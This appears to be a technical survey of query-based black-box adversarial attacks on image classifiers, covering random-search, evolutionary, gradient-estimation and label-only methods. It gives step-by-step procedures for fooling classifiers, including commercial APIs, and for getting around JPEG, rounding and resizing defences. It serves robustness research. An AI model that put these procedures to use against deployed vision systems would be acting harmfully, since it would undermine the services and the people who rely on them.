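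A second version, SimBA-DCT, uses cosine patterns like those of JPEG, but stretched over the whole image and restricted to the coarser ones. For 98% of these patterns, either adding or subtracting lowers the probability of the true class, against 73% of single pixels. On 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, the two versions gave:

| Directions | Goal | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
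|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | any wrong class | 98.6% | 1,665 | 944 |
| Cosine patterns | any wrong class | 97.8% | 1,283 | 582 |
| Single pixels | random target | 100% | 7,899 | 7,038 |
| Cosine patterns | random target | 96.5% | 8,824 | 4,854 |

In the same tests, NES took a mean of 28,174 queries to produce any wrong class and succeeded on 85.4% of the images.

The SimBA paper also includes an attack on Google Cloud Vision, whose preprocessing the attackers did not know. They tried to remove the top three labels from each of 50 images and succeeded on 70% within 5,000 queries. At Google's price of $1.50 per thousand queries, each success cost at most $7.50.

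SimBA's pixel and cosine versions should behave very differently behind rounding. The pixel version changes a value by 51 levels, which is three steps of 4-bit rounding, so the change survives unless the pixel is already near black or white. The cosine version spreads its step of 0.2 over the 50,176 values of one colour channel, so no value changes by more than 0.2 × 2/224, which is 0.46 of a level. If the attacker starts from a clean 8-bit photograph and the pipeline rounds its input to whole levels, every first step rounds back to the original photograph. Neither adding nor subtracting the pattern changes the probability, so SimBA discards the direction and tries the next. It would go through its whole list without changing the image. A larger step would fix this, but an attacker who did not suspect the rounding might conclude that the classifier was robust.

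### Squares at the edge of the budget

Square Attack works within a fixed budget and uses nearly all of it from the first query. The ℓ∞ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour is either ε above or ε below its original value. Each further query then tests one change:

1. Pick a square at a random position.
2. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random, and set every value in the square to the original plus that amount, clipped to the valid range.
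3. Submit the image, and keep the change only if the margin loss is strictly lower than the best so far.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In a 224 × 224 image, they start at 50 × 50 pixels, or 5% of the area, and reach their final size of 3 × 3 after 8,000 of the 10,000 queries.

Andriushchenko and colleagues chose ±ε because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually end up at those values. The squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small square filters across the image. If the filters are 3 × 3 and the attacker may change 36 pixels, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete filter positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 × 18 strip contains none. A change that fills more positions can shift some filter's output more strongly.

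They also tested these choices separately on a ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05:

| Pixels changed per query | Signs | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | one for every value | 401 |
| Scattered at random | one per colour | 339 |
| Square | one for every value | 153 |
| Square | one per colour | 73 |

Most of the saving in queries comes from the shape of the change. Starting from stripes also helps, since starting from random noise instead raised the mean from 73 to 91 queries and the median from 11 to 26.

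With the same budget and a limit of 10,000 queries, the untargeted results on 1,000 ImageNet images were:

| Network | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 31 | 1 |

A median of 1 means that the stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half the images, before any search, although a budget of 0.05 is generous. Under an ℓ2 limit of 5, the attack on ResNet-50 succeeded on 99.3% of images with a median of 170 queries, compared with 87.3% and a median of 467 for SimBA-DCT.

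4-bit rounding should have little effect on Square Attack at ε = 0.05. Switching a value from −ε to +ε moves it by 25.5 on the 0–255 scale, and the rounding levels are only 17 apart, so every switch changes the rounded value. At ε = 2/255, rounding slows the search without stopping it, because a switch moves a value by only 4 and only 4 in every 17 clean values can cross a threshold. A 50 × 50 square holds 7,500 values, so many of them will still cross. But a 3 × 3 square on a patch of even sky may contain just one distinct value per colour. The chance that none of the three can cross is (13/17)³, or about 45%, and then the query is wasted whatever signs the attacker picks.

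JPEG compression should not be much of an obstacle either, because it largely preserves a change that is uniform across a block, and the larger squares cover many whole blocks.

These are only predictions. The paper's evidence on masking comes from handwritten-digit classifiers whose gradients mislead PGD. On one of these, with an ℓ2 budget of 2, PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 59.8%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%.

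### Learning a distribution of perturbations

The attacks so far look for one adversarial image. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, look for a cloud of images, most of which fool the classifier. The cloud is a Gaussian with a fixed width σ, and the attack learns its centre μ. On ImageNet, μ is a 32 × 32 colour grid. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw 300 random grids zᵢ = μ + σuᵢ, where uᵢ is Gaussian noise.
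2. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image, squeeze its values into the range from 0 to 1 with a tanh function, and clip the result to within the budget of the original.
3. Submit the 300 images and compute a loss fᵢ for each. It is the margin loss on log-probabilities, with negative values set to zero.
4. Standardise the losses by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
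5. Move the centre: μ ← μ − (η / 300σ) · Σ f̂ᵢuᵢ, where f̂ᵢ is the standardised loss and η is the step size.

Suppose three draws have losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Standardising them gives 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the centre moves away from the first draw and equally far towards the third. Losses of 9, 5 and 1 would give the same step. If every draw had the same loss, the attack would have no direction to follow. The default limit is 600 rounds, or 180,000 queries.

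Step 5 is an NES gradient estimate, so NATTACK belongs partly to both families. Unlike NES, which clips only after taking a step, NATTACK clips before each query, so the attacker could use any image it measures. Li and colleagues measured the gain from each change against the CIFAR-10 defence that combines adversarial training with encoding pixel values as rows of ones and zeros. NES succeeded on 42.3% of images. Clipping before the query raised this to 54.7%, adding the tanh mapping to 83.3%, and standardising the losses to 90.9%.

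On ImageNet, NATTACK succeeded on 100% of images protected by the input transformations of the 2017 defence paper, compared with 66.5% for NES and 38.3% for ZOO. So NES can be applied to these transformations, and probe size may not explain its failures, since Li and colleagues say they tuned it along with the batch size. The 100% calls for some caution because they also retuned NATTACK for images on which its default settings failed, and because the budget was an ℓ2 distance of 0.05 after normalising by the number of pixels. If that means a root-mean-square change of 0.05, it is ten times the plausible budget of the BPDA attacks on the same defences.

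NATTACK took about 71 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 4 seconds for BPDA. A separate network, trained on earlier attacks to predict a starting centre for the search, reduced NATTACK's time to 48 seconds.

### QuEry Attack

Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, combined GenAttack's evolutionary search with Square Attack's stripes and squares. Their QuEry Attack keeps a population of 70 images, each starting with different random stripes. It chooses each parent by drawing 25 images at random and taking the best. Crossover flattens both parents into rows of pixels and swaps the stretch between two random points. Mutation overwrites a random square with ±ε. Fitness, which the attack minimizes, is the margin loss plus the ℓ2 distance from the original. The distance hardly matters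 in practice, because stripes and squares put nearly every value at the edge of the perturbation budget.

The attack is untargeted. Lapid and colleagues ran it against Inception-v3 on 200 ImageNet images, with at most 84,000 queries each, and chose only images that the network still classified correctly after preprocessing. Each cell gives the median queries and the success rate:

| Preprocessor | ε = 6/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 18/255 |
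|---|---|---|---|
| None | 276 (99.5%) | 22 (100%) | 2 (100%) |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 311 (99.5%) | 14 (97.5%) | 2 (100%) |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 145 (99.5%) | 27 (100%) | 2 (100%) |
| Averaging over 5 × 5 pixels | 144 (99.5%) | 2 (100%) | 1 (100%) |

The paper lists all three preprocessors as non-differentiable, but averaging is differentiable.

None of the preprocessing methods protected the network. At 6/255, JPEG raised the median number of queries by 13%, while rounding and averaging roughly halved it. This is probably because Inception-v3 had been trained on ordinary images, so coarse colours and blur reduced its margin before the attack began. A network retrained on preprocessed images, as in the 2017 defences, might do better.

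In the JPEG row, five of the 200 images survived the attack at 12/255, but only one survived at 6/255. Every change allowed at 6/255 is also allowed at 12/255, so if both runs used the same images, the attack at 12/255 missed adversarial examples for at least four of the five survivors.

Evolution may contribute little to QuEry Attack's results. A median of 1 or 2 queries means that an image from the starting population already worked, before any breeding, and even 276 queries is only about four generations of 70. Square Attack needed about as many queries on the same networks at 6/255, with a median of 263 on Inception-v3 and 248 on ResNet-50, compared with 276 and 211 for QuEry Attack. Lapid and colleagues also stress how much the starting stripes matter.

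### Visible strokes and newer networks

Stripes and squares exploit the filters of convolutional networks. Lapid and colleagues left vision transformers, which have largely overtaken these networks, to future work. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of network with an attack that paints short coloured lines on the image. The lines can be any colour, so the attack has no ε and limits the painted area instead.

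STROKE first adds lines. For each line, it tries 25 random positions, angles and colours and keeps the best, even if the image is no closer to misclassification than before, so tied scores cannot stall this stage. Once the lines cover enough of the image, it starts to refine them. It removes one line, tries 25 replacements, and accepts only improvements. With an area setting of 1% and lines of 18 × 2 pixels, adding lines alone succeeded on 64.0% of images, and refining them raised this to 84.6%.

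Gupta and colleagues compared it with IMPACT, an evolutionary attack from 2025 that breeds irregular patches, and Patch-RS, a random search from 2022 that moves a single patch. All three ran untargeted on a ResNet-50, on the same hardware, with an area setting of 2% and up to 10,000 queries. Failed attacks count as 10,000 in the mean:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
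| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

The greedy and evolutionary searches use nearly the same number of queries, but their computing times differ by a factor of about 100. The success rates make STROKE look slightly better than it is, because its 2% limit applies to the average over a batch of images. Once the network misclassifies an image, the attack adds no more lines to it, which keeps the average down. If half the batch stopped at 0.5%, the harder half could reach 3.5% before the attack stopped adding lines.

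Transformers were no more resistant to STROKE, which succeeded on 95.2% of images with ViT-B/16, 98.4% with Swin-B and 99.8% with DeiT-B, with mean query counts of roughly 600 to 1,100. Attacks toward randomly chosen target classes remain difficult at this query budget. On ResNet-50, STROKE succeeded at these on 43.0% of images, compared with a published 57.8% for IMPACT.

Gupta and colleagues did not test JPEG or bit-depth reduction. Their closest experiment was a small trial in which they photographed finished adversarial images with a phone. STROKE's success rate fell from 99% to 46%, and IMPACT's from 85% to 52%. The camera was not part of the pipeline during the attack, so neither search could adapt to it.

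## Searching in fewer dimensions: low frequencies and borrowed gradients

GenAttack's coarse grid and SimBA's cosine patterns save queries by leaving most possible changes to an image untried. Attacks that estimate gradients can do the same. *Prior Convictions* proves that NES is close to optimal for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Further savings therefore require some advance knowledge of the gradient, called a prior.

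### What a restriction gains and loses

Random directions align less with the gradient as the number of dimensions grows, so an estimate of a given accuracy takes more queries. Suppose the attacker draws directions only from a subspace of m dimensions, which contains a share A² of the gradient's squared length. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, give the cosine between the estimate and the gradient as approximately

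cosine ≈ A · √( q / (q + m − 1) )

where q is the number of directions. For a 224 × 224 image and 50 directions, the cosine without a restriction is 0.018. If a subspace of 2,352 dimensions holds a quarter of the gradient's squared length, A is 0.5 and the cosine rises to 0.072. Without the restriction, this would take about 790 directions.

At this size, the restriction helps if the subspace holds more than about 1.6% of the gradient's squared length. However, the cosine cannot exceed A, no matter how many queries the attacker makes.

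### Building noise from low frequencies

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, restrict the search to coarse patterns. They use the same cosine transform as JPEG, but apply it to the whole image instead of to 8 × 8 blocks. For each colour of a 224 × 224 image, the attacker:

1. makes a 224 × 224 grid of zeros, with one entry for each cosine pattern and the coarsest patterns in the top-left corner;
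2. fills the top-left r × 224 rows and columns with random Gaussian numbers;
3. applies the inverse transform, which turns the grid into a smooth, blotchy noise image.

With r = 1/8, the filled corner is 28 × 28. The three colour channels give 3 × 28 × 28 = 2,352 dimensions, which is 1/64 of 150,528.

The inverse transform preserves the total squared size of the noise, so if the attacker fills 1/64 of the entries without making the numbers larger, each pixel moves only an eighth as far. If the preprocessing includes a rounding step, the noise might then be too small to change the rounded values.

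Guo and colleagues first checked whether adversarial examples exist in such small subspaces. They ran Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack but let it use only the low frequencies:

| r | Dimensions | Success rate | Root-mean-square change, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 |

At r = 1/8 the attack succeeded on every image, though it needed changes about 1.6 times as large. In smaller subspaces it failed on some images, possibly because those subspaces contained no adversarial examples for them.

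### How many queries low frequencies save

Guo and colleagues report that restricting the search to low frequencies reduced queries two- to fourfold in two attacks on a ResNet-50. The larger reduction was for the boundary attack, a label-only method that starts from misclassified random noise and gradually moves it towards the original photograph. At each iteration, the attack adds random noise, steps towards the photograph, and keeps the result only if the classifier still misclassifies it. Using low-frequency noise reduced the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128.

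About half of that saving comes instead from submitting fewer images per iteration. The standard boundary attack submits two, while the low-frequency version submits one because Guo and colleagues fixed the size of its noise step rather than adjusting it. The median number of iterations fell by a factor of about 1.8.

With r = 1/2, the median number of queries for targeted NES fell from 22,389 to 12,444, also a factor of about 1.8. The success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%.

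The best r for the boundary attack varies from image to image. Larger values made fast progress at first and then stalled, while smaller values were slower but eventually found smaller changes to the image. Guo and colleagues therefore ran several values in parallel and repeatedly dropped the worse half.

Low-frequency sampling remains common. *GSBAᴷ* (2025), a score-based attack, uses r = 1/4, or 9,408 dimensions. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) chooses a label-only attack's first direction without any queries, using the frequency content of the clean image.

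### Why low frequencies survive JPEG

JPEG at quality 75 can preserve a uniform change of 2 levels across a block, as in the flat grey example. If the change has the same size but random signs, JPEG rounds most of it away because it is spread thinly over all 64 coefficients.

Noise with r = 1/8 behaves much like the uniform change. Its shortest wavelength is about 16 pixels, twice the width of a block, so the change is mostly constant or gradual within any one block.

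Guo and colleagues tested this by running the boundary attack against JPEG at quality 75 and against rounding to 3 bits, without using knowledge of either preprocessor. They used only images that the pipeline classified correctly after preprocessing. The attack made no progress against either preprocessor with ordinary noise, but with low-frequency noise the mean squared change fell to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries.

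A mean squared change of 0.001 is a generous budget. It allows about 8 levels per value, over six times the root-mean-square change of 0.005 that was probably the limit for the BPDA attacks on the same two preprocessors. The fixed noise step may also have helped, since a large step is more likely to cross a rounding threshold.

The result for 3-bit rounding is harder to explain, because rounding treats each pixel separately. Perhaps the effect of a coarse pattern depends only on the average change over a textured patch, which rounding roughly preserves.

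Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, whose preprocessing they did not know. On a photograph of a dog, the low-frequency attack replaced the top label with "close-up", and the change to the image was fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries. With ordinary noise, the change was still too large after 8,000 queries. They demonstrated this on individual images and did not report a success rate.

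Low frequencies do not help every attack. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) restricted a gradient-based attack to low frequencies. The restriction helped untargeted adversarial examples transfer to defended models, but weakened the white-box attack on NasNet, an undefended network. A white-box attacker already has the gradient, so a restriction can only remove options. They conclude that low frequencies work by exploiting weaknesses in the defences of the time and are not more effective in general.

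### The bandit attack

The attack in *Prior Convictions* uses two priors. The first is that the gradient changes little from one step to the next. Along the path of an NES attack on ImageNet, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

Unlike NES, the bandit attack keeps a running estimate v and corrects it a little at a time. Its name comes from bandit problems, in which a player learns only the result of the move just made. Each round has four steps:

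1. Move the image a small distance along v.
2. Draw a random direction u, and submit the image shifted slightly along v + δu and along v − δu, where δ is a small constant.
3. Compare the two losses to see whether tilting v towards u or away from it would make the classifier do worse.
4. Tilt v in the better direction, by an amount proportional to the difference between the losses.

This takes two queries per round, while NES takes 50 per step with the settings Ilyas and colleagues used. Each correction is very noisy, but v accumulates many of them while the gradient barely changes.

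The second prior is that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. The attack therefore stores v on a coarse grid and copies each value to a square tile of pixels. Tiles k pixels wide reduce the number of dimensions by a factor of k². On Inception-v3, a 50 × 50 grid reduces it from 268,203 to 7,500.

The results below come from 10,000 ImageNet images attacked under an ℓ∞ limit, with at most 10,000 queries each:

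| Attack on Inception-v3 | Failure rate | Mean queries, all successes | Mean queries, images NES also solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit, successive steps only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandit, both priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

The last column is the fairer comparison. Succeeding on more of the difficult images, which take more queries, raises an attack's mean query count, so the first bandit attack looks no faster than NES in the middle column even though it is faster.

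### P-RGF: leaning towards a surrogate's gradient

P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free), the method of Cheng and colleagues, takes the gradient of a surrogate, the substitute model in a transfer attack, and uses it only as a hint. Let v be that gradient scaled to length 1. Each direction the attacker tries is

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · (a random unit direction perpendicular to v)

λ sets how closely the attacker follows the surrogate, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). The best value depends on α, the cosine between v and the target's true gradient, which the attacker can estimate with a few queries. One query along v measures the slope in that direction, and queries along ten random directions give an estimate of the gradient's length. Cheng and colleagues update the length estimate every ten steps.

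The surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate. For Inception-v3 with 50 directions, the formula for λ gives 1 as soon as α exceeds about 0.019. The attacker then uses v and saves the 50 queries, because 50 random directions would give a cosine of only 0.014. If α is negative, the attacker reverses v, so a surrogate is useless only when its gradient is nearly perpendicular to the target's.

With a ResNet-152 as the surrogate, P-RGF cut the mean number of queries against an undefended ResNet-50 from 673 to 265. Adding tiles like those of the bandit attack reduced the mean to 232.

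Cheng and colleagues also attacked three defended ImageNet pipelines with at most 10,000 queries per image. The ℓ2 budget corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 levels. The guided denoiser is a neural network that cleans images before classification. The table gives success rates:

| Directions | JPEG | Random resizing and padding | Guided denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.5% | 19.5% | 50.3% |
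| Random, leaning towards the surrogate | 61.4% | 60.4% | 51.4% |
| Tiled | 70.4% | 54.9% | 83.7% |
| Tiled, leaning towards the surrogate | 81.1% | 82.3% | 89.6% |

Without JPEG, random directions succeeded on 97.7% of images and the combined method on 99.1%. JPEG therefore appears to protect 56% of images against random directions but only 18% against the combined method. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, success rates against JPEG were lower but in the same order, rising from 27.1% to 64.0%.

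These are results for 10,000 queries. With up to 1.6 million, SPSA brought accuracy behind JPEG to 0% at a much smaller perturbation budget.

The probes may also have been too small. Cheng and colleagues used the same settings with and without a defence, and at those settings a typical probe moves each value by 0.0001, about a fortieth of a level. Rounding to whole levels before JPEG would erase most of such a probe, so the priors could have helped partly by making up for poor measurements.

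### Subspace Attack

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) keeps the bandit attack's running gradient estimate but replaces its random directions with gradients from other networks. At each step, the attacker picks one of several reference models at random, computes its gradient at the current image, and uses two queries to decide how much to adjust the estimate in that direction.

If the target's gradient has little in common with those of the reference models, the attack has no useful directions to search. Yan and colleagues therefore use dropout, which switches off random parts of the reference model before each gradient is computed, to produce a wider variety of directions. On CIFAR-10, with reference models trained on only 2,000 images, dropout reduced the failure rate from 9.6% to 0.3%.

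For ImageNet, they trained three small ResNets on 75,000 images that the target had not seen in training. Against Inception-v3 with a perturbation budget of 0.05, the attack failed on 1.1% of images and took a median of 96 queries. The bandit attack with both priors failed on 4.2% and took a median of 222. The attack failed on 2.6% of images against an Inception-v3 with ensemble adversarial training, the only defended ImageNet model they tested. They did not test preprocessors.

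Later methods learn the subspace. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes several, including DifAttack, which trains a network to separate an image's adversarial features from its visible content and then searches only the adversarial features. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026), Liu, Shi and colleagues train a network to compress a reference model's gradients, then draw random directions from the compressed space. On an ImageNet transformer, this reduced the median ℓ2 change found by HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, from 1.63 to 1.07.

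Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that adversarial changes are low-dimensional. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 scores, so its loss gradient at any image is a combination of at most 1,000 vectors. The proof doesn't tell an attacker where to search, because those vectors depend on the target model and change from image to image. The paper's experiments are better evidence that a subspace learned from one model is useful against another.

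### When a prior misleads

A preprocessor that blurs the image also blurs the pipeline's gradient, so low frequencies hold a larger share of it. Shrinking has a similar effect. If a pipeline shrinks a 448 × 448 image to 224 × 224, the gradient has 602,112 values but can vary in at most 150,528 dimensions, mostly coarse ones. An attacker who searches in low frequencies benefits even without knowing that the preprocessor exists.

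Borrowed gradients are riskier because the surrogate usually has no preprocessor. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), attacks that ignored the compression step barely changed the accuracy of a ResNet-50 behind JPEG or either of two learned compressors. Attacks that followed gradients through the compressor greatly weakened all three defences.

A surrogate's gradient can be a useful prior even when every adversarial example built on the surrogate fails to transfer. The gradient may still have a cosine similarity of 0.02 with the pipeline's, which is enough for P-RGF. Cheng and colleagues' results for JPEG are consistent with this, but they blurred the surrogate's gradient before using it against defended models, which probably made it more like the gradient of a pipeline with JPEG.

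Against the guided denoiser, biasing the search towards the surrogate's gradient raised the success rate by only about one percentage point. The gradient was more useful when Cheng and colleagues instead averaged it with an ordinary random estimate, which gave a success rate of 66.6%. How an attack combines a prior with its own measurements can therefore matter as much as the prior.

A prior can also help at first and hurt later. Cheng and colleagues found that the surrogate's gradient became less useful as the attack went on. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, report a similar pattern for a label-only attack on an ImageNet transformer, ViT. The table gives the mean ℓ2 change needed, so lower is better for the attacker:

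| Surrogates | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 42.8 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT | 26.5 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so its gradients probably resemble a transformer's less than those of ConViT, which is partly a transformer. The attack measures how useful each prior is and weights it accordingly, but when the classifier returns only labels, each measurement takes several queries. A poor surrogate therefore uses queries even when the attack gives it little weight.

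For adversarially trained targets, Ma and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates and got the best results with two. Similarly, an attacker could handle preprocessing by putting a likely preprocessor, or a differentiable approximation of it, in front of the surrogate before computing the gradient. This would require no extra queries, but nobody seems to have measured how much it helps P-RGF or Subspace Attack on ImageNet.

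## Resizing, cropping and compression under label-only attack

Knowing the preprocessor also helps attackers who have no surrogate and see no scores. The best evidence comes from label-only attacks that look for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Sitawarin and colleagues ran four of them against ImageNet pipelines, with and without knowledge of the preprocessor. Without that knowledge, an ordinary resizing step made the attacks' changes up to seven times as large.

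### Following the class boundary

Since a label-only attacker learns something only where the label changes, HopSkipJump works at the boundary between two classes. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, give it as a loop:

1. Find any misclassified image. For an untargeted attack, blend the photograph with more and more random noise until the label changes. For a targeted attack, take a photograph of the target class.
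2. Search along the straight line from this image to the original photograph, halving the interval each time, until the label changes within a tiny distance. Keep the point on the misclassified side.
3. Submit B images x + δu around that point, where u is a random direction of length 1 and δ is the probe size. Record φ = +1 for each one that the classifier gets wrong and −1 for each one that it gets right.
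4. Estimate the direction in which the wrong class gains ground as v = Σ(φ − φ̄)u / (B − 1), where φ̄ is the average answer.
5. Step along v. In round t, try the current distance from the photograph divided by √t, and halve the step until the result is misclassified.
6. Return to step 2.

The step along v moves the image deeper into the wrong class. The line back to the photograph then usually crosses the boundary closer to the photograph than before.

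For example, suppose an image has two values and the wrong class gains fastest in the direction (3, 1). With random signs as probes, for simplicity, (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) land on the wrong-class side, and their opposites land on the other. Averaging φu over all four gives (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.95 with (3, 1). The labels show which side each probe fell on but not how far it was from the boundary.

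If the loss is smooth and the number of directions B is much smaller than the number of image values d, a label-only attacker needs only 57% more directions (a factor of π/2) to estimate the gradient as well as an attacker who sees scores. The label-only estimate has a cosine of about √(2B/πd) with the gradient, compared with √(B/d) for scores from the same number of directions. With the 100 directions that Chen and colleagues use in the first round, the label-only cosine on a 224 × 224 image is about 0.02. Most of the disadvantage of seeing only labels comes from having to find the boundary again in every round.

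Against a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 2.30 after 5,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000. Boundary Attack, which relies on random steps, was at 31.95 after 5,000. Sign-OPT measures the distance from the photograph to the boundary in a given direction, then adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. QEBA estimates directions much as HopSkipJump does, but draws its probes from a coarser grid.

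All of these rely on getting consistent answers. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), small amounts of randomness in the labels are enough to break HopSkipJump.

### What a crop costs

Most preprocessors turn many different images into the same one. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) gives an example in which nearest-neighbour resizing shrinks a 4 × 4 image to 2 × 2 by keeping four of the 16 pixels, so the other 12 don't affect the result. An attack that changes one pixel at a time would give the classifier an input it had already seen whenever it picked one of those 12, and an attack that changes all the pixels at once would add noise to them for no benefit.

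The centre crop from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224 is a good case for working out the price. Suppose an unaware attack spreads its changes evenly over the image, and the part inside the crop has an ℓ2 length of 1. The full image has 256²/224² = 1.306 times as many pixels as the crop, so the squared length of the whole change is 1.306. Its length is √1.306, or 1.143, and the attack pays 14.3% more than it needs to:

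extra distance = √(256²/224²) − 1 = 256/224 − 1 = 0.143

Sitawarin and colleagues give the same estimate, 0.14. Their formula gives √1.306 − 1 = 0.143, but it is easy to misread with the −1 inside the square root, which gives √0.306 = 0.553. This second number is the length of the wasted change on the border relative to the useful change inside the crop. The two changes are perpendicular, so their combined length is √(1² + 0.553²) = 1.143, or 14% more than the useful change alone. This increase in length is also different from the share of pixels that the crop removes, which is 23%.

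The measured distances agree with 14%. Unaware attacks found distances about 8–16% larger than attacks that left the border alone.

The same reasoning predicts a much larger effect for nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 × 1,024 to 224 × 224, which discards 95% of the pixels. The distance should grow by a factor of 1,024/224, or 4.57. HopSkipJump's mean distance was 3.6 without a preprocessor, so it should be 16.5 with resizing, which matches what Sitawarin and colleagues measured.

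This increase comes partly from the ℓ2 norm. Distances of 3.6 on the small image and 16.5 on the large one both correspond to a root-mean-square change of 2.4 levels out of 255. The unaware attacker only has to spread noise of the same strength over 21 times as many pixels. Under an ℓ∞ budget, extending that noise to the discarded pixels would not increase the measured distance.

A transfer experiment with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is consistent with this, although transfer is a different kind of attack. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) restored each target network's usual resizing and cropping, and average accuracy under attack rose only from 86.16% to 87.79%.

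### Hiding an image in the pixels that count

The discarded pixels also allow a cruder attack, called an image-scaling attack, which replaces only the pixels that the resizing step uses, so that a large picture of one thing shrinks to a small picture of another. The attack requires no weakness in the classifier, which correctly labels the small picture it receives.

In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) hid 299 × 299 ImageNet images in 2,000 × 2,000 ones by overwriting about 9% of the pixels. Inception-v3's accuracy on the large images fell from 86.9% to 0.2%, and it recognised the hidden images 86.6% of the time. TensorFlow's resizing function was vulnerable at its default settings, but turning on antialiasing, which averages over many more input pixels, brought accuracy on the large images back to 82.1%.

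Antialiasing is less reassuring when the attacker can also exploit the classifier. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) changed how a label-only attack samples its noise to account for resizing. They found that most existing defences against scaling attacks were ineffective when the scaling step and the classifier were attacked together.

### Going around the preprocessor

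Sitawarin and colleagues' bypassing attack handles cropping and resizing, but requires a pipeline that accepts images of any size. If the pipeline resizes images to 224 × 224, the attacker first shrinks the photograph to that size, then runs an ordinary label-only attack on the small version. The pipeline's resizing then has no effect, so every query reaches the classifier unaltered.

The attacker then has a small adversarial image and needs a large one. The recovery step looks for the image closest to the original photograph that shrinks to exactly the small adversarial image. For a crop, this means pasting the original border back. Resizing is a linear operation, which a matrix M can represent, and the answer has a closed form:

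large adversarial image = x + M⁺ · (small adversarial image − Mx)

Here x is the original photograph and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which gives the smallest input change that produces the required output. Suppose an output pixel is the average of two input pixels and has to rise by 4 levels. Raising one input pixel by 8 would work, at an ℓ2 distance of 8. The pseudo-inverse raises both by 4, which reduces the distance to 5.7.

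Bilinear resizing averages four input pixels for each output pixel, so the attacker needs a larger perturbation than with nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies one. For resizing from 1,024 to 224, the weights give an average factor of about 1.57, so a distance of 3.6 should become 5.7. The bypassing attack reached 6.0. This increase comes from measuring distance on the larger image, whereas the unaware attack's rise to 25.5 came from a failure of the attack.

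### Rounding and JPEG

Rounding and JPEG can't be bypassed in this way, because their outputs take only certain values and the attack needs to move freely. The biased-gradient attack keeps working on the original image but changes three parts of HopSkipJump:

- The attacker runs the preprocessor on each probe before submitting it. Rounding a rounded image does nothing, so the classifier receives exactly what the attacker sent.
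- The direction estimate uses the change that is left after preprocessing, t(x + δu) − t(x), instead of u. A pixel that rounding returned to its old value counts as unchanged.
- This estimate describes the classifier's input, so the attacker carries it back to the original image through a differentiable version of the preprocessor, as in BPDA.

A recovery step follows here too, minimising the squared distance from the photograph plus λ times the squared difference between the preprocessed image and the adversarial one. The attacker searches for the smallest λ that still gives a misclassified image, usually in ten attempts of one query each.

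### Results for untargeted HopSkipJump

Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with 1,000 random ImageNet test images and 5,000 queries for each. They tried several settings of every attack and reported the best. They also adapted Gao and colleagues' sampling method to preprocessors other than resizing. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances, to be compared with 3.6 for the classifier alone:

| Preprocessor | Unaware | Gao and colleagues' sampling | Aware | Aware attack |
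|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.6 | bypassing |
| Nearest-neighbour, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.9 | 3.7 | bypassing |
| Bilinear, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | bypassing |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.9 | biased-gradient |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 7.5 | 5.9 | 3.9 | biased-gradient |
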